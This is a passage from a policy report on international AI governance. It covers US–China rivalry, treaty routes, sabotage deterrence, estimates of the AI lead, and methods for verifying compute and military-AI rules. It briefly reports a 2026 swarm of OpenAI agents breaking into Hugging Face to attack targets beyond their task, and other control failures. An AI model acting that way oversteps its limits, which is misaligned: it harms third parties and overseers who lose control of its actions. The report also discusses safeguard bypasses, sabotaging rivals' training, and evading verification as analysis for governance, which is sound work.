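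Many governments have reason to like China's offer, which includes training and technology as well as a place in the discussions. A country with few chips and engineers may worry more about being unable to use AI than about losing control of it.

Washington sees the same proposals as a rival's strategy. China's opposition to monopolies and exclusive groups also applies to American export controls on chips, so a government that endorsed it would be siding with China against those controls. A headquarters in Shanghai could give Beijing influence over the staff and the agenda. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's speech, accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

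China has also supported global institutions more readily than military limits. It did not endorse the Seoul or A Coruña texts, and in 2025 it abstained on autonomous weapons. The organisation it proposes would deal mainly with development and standards, and would not by itself restrain any country's military. The Chinese debate on existential risk suggests that some of China's concern about safety is real, but a vote for the organisation would be weak evidence that a government, including China's, would accept limits on weapons.

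If distrust keeps the United States out of a body that most developing countries join, China will have more say in the body's standards, which is the outcome Washington fears. The two governments handled this better in 2024, when neither blocked the other's resolution in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July, both without a vote. Both were easy to support because neither set any limits.

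### Consensus or majority

Under the consensus rule, one government can block a treaty that all the others support. A majority can instead adopt a treaty by vote, but it will bind only the states that ratify it, which may not include those that build the weapons.

One reply is to draft by consensus for as long as possible and then vote, as governments did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China and Russia abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has stayed out. The United States signed but never ratified it, and President Trump said in 2019 that it would not.

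The nuclear test-ban treaty took the same route in 1996, with a worse result. India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum that works by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But India was also one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, so it could still block it. A treaty on autonomous weapons that went through the Assembly would need rules that let it take effect even if any one state refused to ratify.

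Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now pursue rules outside the CCW. They would probably get fewer votes than the annual resolutions do. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, according to Edwards, while 164 voted for the mild resolution of 2025. Some of the 130 might also hesitate to open negotiations if the United States, their ally or main arms supplier, had refused to join.

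Defenders of consensus answer that a weaker text could protect more people if it bound the armies that use these weapons most. Their argument would be strong if the United States and Russia were moving towards a text they could accept. But in November 2026, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions, and Russia kept objecting until the text contained nothing binding.

The choice also depends on which danger the treaty addresses. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain the armies of its members even if Russia never joined, as other bans have done without the nuclear powers. A treaty on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would not bind the companies most likely to build it. An Assembly majority could pressure the two governments, but it could not bind them without their consent.

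Supporters of a binding protocol could still achieve more in the next two years than they did at the conference. They could announce early that they will take the finished draft to the Assembly if the CCW fails to adopt it in 2028. Russia and the United States could then no longer be sure that blocking the draft in Geneva would stop it, so they would have some reason to bargain over a text that might go ahead without them.

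## Keep the lead and deter rivals

American resistance to binding rules in Geneva fits a wider view that a country ahead in AI should rely on its own strength. Its supporters can still back hotlines, talks and safety laws at home, but they object to limits that would hold their own country back in exchange for a rival's promise.

### The Trump administration's case

President Trump made this argument to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared people who fear the technology with those who had warned about climate change (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he also promised to lead "safely and responsibly", with the Department of Justice keeping watch, and said he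 would not stifle the growth of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins comes from his Truth Social posts the week before, according to *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in another post he called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

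In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*).

The policy predates Trump's speech. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* describes how Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI. Kratsios has also defended the independence and sovereignty of nations. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad designed with AI's help. The administration seems to accept part of this point, because it agreed to the incident channel with China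 within three days of Trump's speech, though the channel limits neither country's AI.

### Why a state might prefer a lead to a treaty

Trump said little about why an agreement would fail. Other supporters of an American lead have better arguments, the first of which is that a rival could cheat. If one country stops and the other secretly continues, the agreement puts the cheat ahead. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The United States had given up its own programme, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that fell behind in superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent.

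The second argument is that a lead could be decisive in war. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, says that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

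This strategy works better for cyberattacks than for most weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a country would lead in. An army that wants AI-driven drones also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and a better model supplies none of them. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter.

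Supporters also argue that the world is safer if the more careful country is ahead. A developer with a comfortable lead can delay a release to fix a problem, but may not dare to if a rival is just behind. Anthropic reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

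Those figures are about misuse, and the DeepSeek model dates from 2025. They don't show that American companies keep better control of their own agents. The best-known failures of control, in the summer of 2026, involved agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Other governments may also trust neither of the two leading countries. Roytburg reports that before the General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, and that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

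Finally, a lead may help in negotiations, as Bessent argued in May. Anthropic likewise thinks that safety talks have the best prospects when the American advantage is large. But the further ahead a country is, the less it gains from limits, and its rival has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place.

### A lead held by democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which democracies hold the lead together. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too preferred to stop competing and take the benefits.

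In September 2026, Amodei still wanted democracies to lead, but he no longer wanted them to go as fast as they could. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to attack targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

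He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
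3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the last step involves China. Amodei argues that until it succeeds, democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He also wants measures to hold China back. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his view that these could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. In 2024 he valued the lead mainly as a source of power, but by 2026 he also wanted democracies to use some of it for safety.

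Amodei and Trump therefore agree about China but about little else. Amodei had already called in 2026 for binding domestic regulation of AI, modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft. Trump singled him out by name on Truth Social and reminded AI companies of the government's criminal and regulatory powers over them.

Critics in China and the West found different faults with the plan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its development. Xiang also saw a commercial motive. Anthropic stands to gain from rules that weaken its Chinese competitors, so its evidence deserves extra scrutiny, though it may still be right.

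Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon or a failure to control AI would harm people both inside and outside the coalition. A closed group would also struggle to verify what outsiders were doing or persuade them that its rules were legitimate. Amodei can reply that he proposes to include China eventually, and that a coalition can act while others are still arguing.

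Bauschard's objection is harder to answer. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that advanced AI could escape human control. His concern about China is that its leaders would use advanced AI to dominate the democracies, which they could do only if it obeyed them. Both dangers are possible, but they call for different policies. If the systems are likely to escape, an American one is dangerous too, and a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down.

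### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state could also try to stop its rivals from winning without trying to win itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

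1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower all the others, and a state that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project whether they expect it to succeed or to fail.
2. They also have the means. Spies can follow the project's progress, and hackers can quietly spoil its training runs. If that fails, a rival can openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb them.
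3. A government that expects this response gains little from a dash for superintelligence, so it holds back.
4. To prevent war by mistake, governments should make clear in advance what would provoke sabotage and how it might escalate. They should also build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that the United States and China were already in this position, so deterrence would not depend on a signed treaty. Their strategy also called for keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and for staying competitive, for instance by making more chips in the United States. But they opposed an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because they expected China to sabotage it or strike back. This conflicts with Amodei's 2024 strategy, which called for democracies to gain clear military superiority.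 Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that a nuclear-armed rival would let that happen.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation would come after an attack, whereas a state that bombed a data centre would be striking first, at a project that had not yet hurt anyone and might never work. Its rival could reasonably doubt that it would risk a war to do so.

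*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argued that governments would struggle to see how close a rival was to building superintelligence. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the software in it. A government could miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or attack a project that was years from success.

Rivals also need to know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues were most worried about a project in which AI carried out AI research by itself, with each generation building the next. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that by then it might be too late to intervene, so deterrence would need earlier and clearer limits. This has become more pressing because, according to Amodei, this kind of self-improvement has begun across the industry, though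 people still direct it. A rival would have to decide how much automation is too much, and there is no obvious threshold.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line, that governments can make the line clearer by talking to each other, and that the alternatives are worse. History gives the first point some support, since nuclear powers have deliberately kept their thresholds vague for decades, but a nuclear explosion is easier to recognise than a forbidden AI project. The second point brings MAIM closer to an agreement than its name suggests, because two governments that agreed which projects were forbidden and let each other check for them would have most of the elements of a treaty.

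Nonzero and Bauschard worry that the threats would fail and the attacks would happen. As one country nears superintelligence, the country in second place has a growing incentive to cripple the leader's programme by any means. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects if they believed American companies were close to superintelligence. So a very large lead could be more dangerous than a small one, at least for a while.

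### How far behind China is

Both the coalition plan and Trump's slogan assume a lead that is large enough to use and likely to last. That lead has been hard to measure. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that one company in China could now make frontier or near-frontier models, compared with three to five in the United States.

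Two newer estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmark scores and put the gap at about three months on 3 December, when the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The research group Epoch AI (2026) looked only at cybersecurity and put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October.

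| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | American companies and the nearest Chinese one, if the United States paused | About 6 months |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | American frontier models and those of the top Chinese laboratories | At least several months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | The best open-weight model and the best public closed ones, on general benchmarks | About 3 months |

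Each of these figures measures something different, so together they don't show a steady trend. Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI measured the gap between the two countries directly. Their comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which could change the result in either direction. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so for a time one of the strongest American models was missing from any public comparison. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models to themselves, so the best open-weight model may not be the best Chinese one.

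Benchmarks that test skills such as finding flaws in a program also don't measure whether an air force has secret data to train the model on, secure links to its drones, or officers who know when to ignore the software. Anthropic reports that China's military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An army that uses a slightly weaker model well could be ahead of one that hardly uses a better model.

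The same lead in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, three months brings as much progress as six months used to. If AI keeps speeding up its own development and American companies have the best AI, their lead could grow quickly even without tighter export rules, though the rival's research may speed up too.

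### Chips, offshore computing and distillation

The United States has a much larger lead in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The Huawei figures exclude chips from other Chinese producers, older stocks, and foreign chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

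MIRI's researchers estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. By a rough calculation, a laboratory with one-eleventh of the leader's compute and equally good methods would then need a little over two years to match what the leader can do today, or about 16 months if its compute also doubled every year. Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies could secure a similar lead, of 12 to 24 months, by acting now.

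The actual gap is much shorter, partly because a country with fewer chips can concentrate them on a few models. Anthropic, which acknowledges the talent of Chinese researchers, gives two other reasons.

First, Chinese companies get around export controls. The United States introduced its first sweeping controls in October 2022, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises them as a unilateral attempt to deny China advantages that American officials never specified. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to press reports cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The rules in force in May 2026 did not prevent this because they covered chip sales, not remote use. Washington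 tightened limits on China's access again on 16 November, and bills in Congress would go further.

The second is distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This costs far less than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. In July 2026 the company argued that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly, and asked for tighter export controls (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

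In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and it is common among developers everywhere.

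Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control (Chhabra (2025)). This is plausible because a government can inspect a shipment of servers more easily than it can recognise a dishonest customer among millions. But export controls had been in force for four years when Raschka found a gap of three months. Although the controls may have kept the gap from closing, they have not yet produced the lead that Anthropic describes.

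### What a few months are worth

If China is only a few months behind, the case for relying on a lead is weaker than its supporters suggest. If an American model discovered a new kind of cyberattack, the United States would have an advantage until a Chinese model could do the same. A lead of three to seven months might be long enough to repair the most important American systems, but it is hardly long enough to settle a contest between nuclear powers. The lead also gives little protection against anyone else, because Russia or a criminal group can download Chinese open-weight models as soon as they are released.

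Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Public estimates suggest that their lead is shorter than the delay he wants. To get that delay, democracies would have to either widen their lead first, which could take years and provoke China, or bring China into the slowdown.

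A short lead is just as much a problem for people who want the United States to stop alone, because a six-month pause could use up the whole lead. In the worked example, there was still one reason to stop if a second racer would add enough to the risk of catastrophe, but a government that doubts the added risk is that large would see only the loss of its lead.

Distillation makes this loss less certain. A company that learns from American models can catch up quickly, but only to models that already exist. If American developers paused, Chinese ones would soon run out of better models to learn from and have to do more of the research themselves, with fewer chips. They would probably still move ahead in time, though perhaps more slowly than their recent progress suggests. The more their progress depends on distillation, as Washington says it does, the less dangerous an American pause would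 be.

Deterrence by sabotage depends less on who is ahead. When two countries are close in AI capability, each has more reason to think it could still stop the other, and neither has an advantage that the other must destroy at once. But each also has less time to find out what an alarming project by the other really is.

*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amodei said he would go beyond a slowdown and support a pause in frontier development only as part of a global freeze that included China and that others could verify. With such a freeze, the United States would not need to build a longer lead first, provided that inspectors could tell whether Chinese laboratories had stopped.

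## Can rival powers check each other's compliance?

Nearly every binding proposal, including the freeze that Amodei would accept, depends on inspectors. Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around verification because the United States and China do not trust each other.

How hard it is to check compliance depends on what a rule covers. Training a frontier model occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, while using a finished model can take seconds on computers almost anywhere. AI in a weapon runs inside equipment that its owner hides from rivals. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expected the same effort to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

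*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two jobs for data-centre inspectors. They must confirm that a government is telling the truth about the computing it declares, and that it has no large undeclared computing sites.

### A large training run seen from outside

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 2.9 million chip-days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That rate is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, which allows for the large share of time chips spend waiting for data. About 29,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

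Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which the site must remove. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that a data centre above about 10 MW usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building its size. In a test they cite, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A 100 kW facility fits entirely in a 12-metre container. Electricity records can help, but only if the power company cooperates.

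A run of 40 MW is therefore well above the level at which satellites work. But several changes would reduce what they could see.

| Change to the run | Power at each site |
|---|---|
| None: one site for 100 days | 40 MW |
| Chips do twice as much work per watt | 20 MW |
| Better methods need a third of the compute | 13 MW |
| Better chips and better methods together | 7 MW |
| The original run, split over five sites | 8 MW |
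| The original run, at one site for 400 days | 10 MW |

At the rate of progress MIRI estimates, the better methods in the table would arrive in about a year. Splitting a run across sites has drawbacks. The sites must exchange data, and each needs its own power supply and staff, who might reveal the run. Splitting also doesn't reduce the number of chips, and a slower run gives other developers time to get ahead. These obstacles may shrink, though, and to be cautious, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers would learn to train across many sites with little loss.

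Satellites would be much less useful for checking compliance with a stricter limit. A run at MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 290 chips for 100 days and draw 0.4 MW. Checking compliance with that ceiling would have to rely on knowing where the chips are.

### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new AI chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, because so few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today.

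Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, and the 10²⁶ run needs less than 3% of those. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

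A chip register would also show a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is. A rival following the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues described could use this information to choose targets, so governments might share it only with a body that both sides trusted.

### Checking what a known data centre computes

An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, and bomb-grade material differs physically from reactor fuel. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical traces distinguish permitted from prohibited computations in a data centre. This matters for a pause in frontier development because companies would probably keep serving customers with existing models, and inspectors would have to make sure that the same chips were not also training a successor.

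Rival powers can most readily check each other's compliance by sending inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. If the parties still didn't trust the monitoring, they could disclose everything their chips were running, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they were off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching off the chips as a last resort, because the owner would lose all the income from running existing models.

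Engineers hope to avoid that choice with devices that check a computation without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. A developer declares a training run and records its code, data and results, but keeps them secret.
2. Equipment on the data centre's network turns the traffic between chips into cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if the developer altered it later.
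3. The developer brings the records to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the records match the commitments.
4. The computers test whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by repeating parts of it. Each government learns the result but sees neither the other's model nor its secret tests.

Power meters could add a further check. If a site used much more electricity than its declared work required, inspectors would ask what else it had been computing.

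Nobody has yet built a full scheme for checking compliance, but some of the parts exist. Recent chips, including the H100, have "confidential computing" features that keep data secret while proving which program ran. But MIRI warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and here the attacker may be the chip's owner. Separate devices attached to the network would be easier for both countries to inspect, because they can be built from simpler parts than AI chips.

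Newer research addresses parts of the verification problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, without altering the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents software that recognises training from the operating data that chips already report. Sharing this data would reveal much less than sharing the code or the model, but inspectors would need to know that the owner had not falsified it. Neither method helps if the chips are at a site inspectors don't know about.

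Insiders such as engineers may know about undeclared sites or false declarations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and ordinary spying the quickest methods to set up, but cannot say how well these would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened they are. A witness is less likely to come forward from a small military team than from a company with thousands of employees, and a government can punish informants.

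| Method | Readiness | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use; weak below about 10 MW | Location and approximate size of sites |
| Chip register | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for old ones | A country's total computing power and where it is |
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | Layout, equipment and possibly trade secrets |
| Security features in chips | Some on sale; not proven against states | Little, if they work; models and data if they fail |
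| Network devices and power meters | Components exist; complete system unbuilt | Little by design; timing and scale of work |
| Neutral data centre | Unbuilt | Ideally only whether a run passed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now; reliability unknown | Whatever the person knows |

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several largely independent methods, so that a cheating government would have to evade all of them. If three fully independent methods each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they have about a 66% chance. In the lower-risk case of the earlier example, this would cut the penalty needed to deter cheating from 10 to about 4.6. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a government that can silence an informant can probably also coach its engineers for interviews.

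Even a small hidden site can be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could develop better training methods on a small secret cluster, then use them in its large, monitored data centres. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the declared training runs. They would miss methods used only at the secret site, but the country could do less with those methods without its largest data centres.

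### Checking the use of finished models

Rules on use might forbid a company from helping anyone design a pathogen, or allow only approved models to run in large data centres. The second rule is easier to check, because network equipment could record a fingerprint of each model, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprints of models that had passed their tests.

Checking what people ask a model is harder. A request to find flaws in a program could come from its owner or from an attacker, so inspectors might need to know who asked and why. That would expose customers' private business as well as state secrets. Thorough checks can also take many times longer than producing the model's answer.

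Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of a company's exchanges. The company would first commit to a record of every exchange, and inspectors would choose which to examine only afterwards, so the company could not prepare a clean selection. If one exchange in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only ten in a billion did, the same sample would have only about a 0.003% chance. Sampling can reveal a company that routinely ignores a rule, but it would almost certainly miss a few exchanges that helped someone make a weapon.

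Compliance checks can't reach an open-weight model on a private computer. A government worried about such a model would have to test it before release, and MIRI notes that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Controlling training would not fully solve the problem either. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a model can gain new abilities when it has more computing power to reason with, without any new training run. A treaty that counted only training compute would miss these gains.

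### Would superintelligence be easier to hide than a nuclear programme?

This claim, which a British peer has made, is wrong about the largest training runs as developers now conduct them. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on well under 1 MW. Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly only in 2009. The training run in the example needs at least 40 times as much power as a one-bomb-a-year plant, and its chips come from a few suppliers.

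Prohibited AI work at a known site is probably harder to detect than prohibited nuclear work. Nuclear inspectors can track declared material, take samples from surfaces and watch equipment with cameras. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods could carry over to AI. Counting chips resembles counting nuclear material, and inspectors can visit both kinds of site. But a swab from a server would not reveal what it had computed, and a data centre that answers customers' questions during the day could run prohibited work at night.

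AI may also become easier to hide, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb isn't falling similarly. A finished model is also easier to move than uranium, because a thief or an official can copy it onto a few storage drives and leave the original in place.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it needed ten times as much as the example, with the same chips and schedule, the site would draw about 400 MW and be very hard to hide. If better methods cut the requirement to a few hundred chips, the site could be easier to hide than an enrichment plant. The claim may therefore become true later, which is a reason to find and register existing chips before so few are enough.

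### Why weapons software is harder to check

Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a human order. If inspectors approved that one, its owner could install the other's software after they left.

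Harack and colleagues examine several ways round this problem. A state could prove that a drone's AI has no connection to the mechanism that fires its weapon, but inspectors would need to see the design and might learn how to defeat the drone. Even then, a distant computer could send the order to fire in place of a person, though the drone would have to stay in contact with that computer, which would at least limit where it could operate. The state could instead show that the drone's onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy, but this would also reveal design details and would become less convincing as software gets more efficient.

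A more ambitious approach is to certify a model and then prove that the drone contains that model and no other. Harack and colleagues think the necessary hardware might be possible after several years of focused work, but they are very uncertain. Armies also update software often, especially in war, and each update would need a new check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting tamper-resistant devices to military systems, but leaves open whether anyone could turn arms control promises into rules that a device can test. A duty to exercise human judgement, for example, would be harder to write as code than a simple limit on a drone's speed.

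Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a plan to monitor the compute that each country uses for military AI. Monitoring might detect a very large military model. But software that recognises tanks needs far less compute than a frontier model, and an army can adapt a commercial model that inspectors have counted as civilian.

For now, rivals could learn more by checking how armed forces work than by checking the software itself. Trump and Xi's November agreement on human involvement would be a good place to start, since neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

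- **Command procedures.** Each government could state who must approve an attack, what that person must see first and whether they can stop it afterwards. Rivals could send observers to exercises, as NATO and the Soviet bloc agreed to do in 1986. The observers would see how officers behave in peacetime, which might not be how they behave under fire.
- **Test records.** A summary could list the conditions in which an army had tested a system, how often it chose the wrong target and what officers changed as a result. It would not have to include the software, but even error rates could tell an enemy when the system is weak.
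- **Logs.** A weapon could record what its sensors detected, what its software recommended and when a person approved the attack. The army could send out cryptographic commitments at the time and open the full records months or years later. Harack and colleagues say this needs no speculative technology, although storage may be a problem and inspectors would still have to establish that the logs were genuine.

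Logs shared after a delay can't stop an unlawful attack, but they could show that a commander approved hundreds of targets after spending only a few seconds on each. Checking approval times would be a better test of human control than checking for a signature at the end of each order. States are less likely to open the records of nuclear command systems, because these could show an enemy how to interrupt a launch order. Pledges about those systems will probably rest on trust and intelligence gathering for a long time.

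### How long a working system would take

Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. A crash programme to cover a few key data centres would take about a year, and a wider, more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, because companies must first design the chips and then replace enough of the old ones. All these estimates assume that governments want the system to work.

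After three years of progress at the rate MIRI estimates, developers could match the 10²⁶ run with about a twenty-seventh of the compute, or 1.5 MW for 100 days. A verification system designed around large sites could therefore be out of date soon after it was ready. It would help to start developing verification methods before governments agree on a treaty. Daley says scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty, and thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

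Some work on verification has begun outside government. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published a study of possible methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

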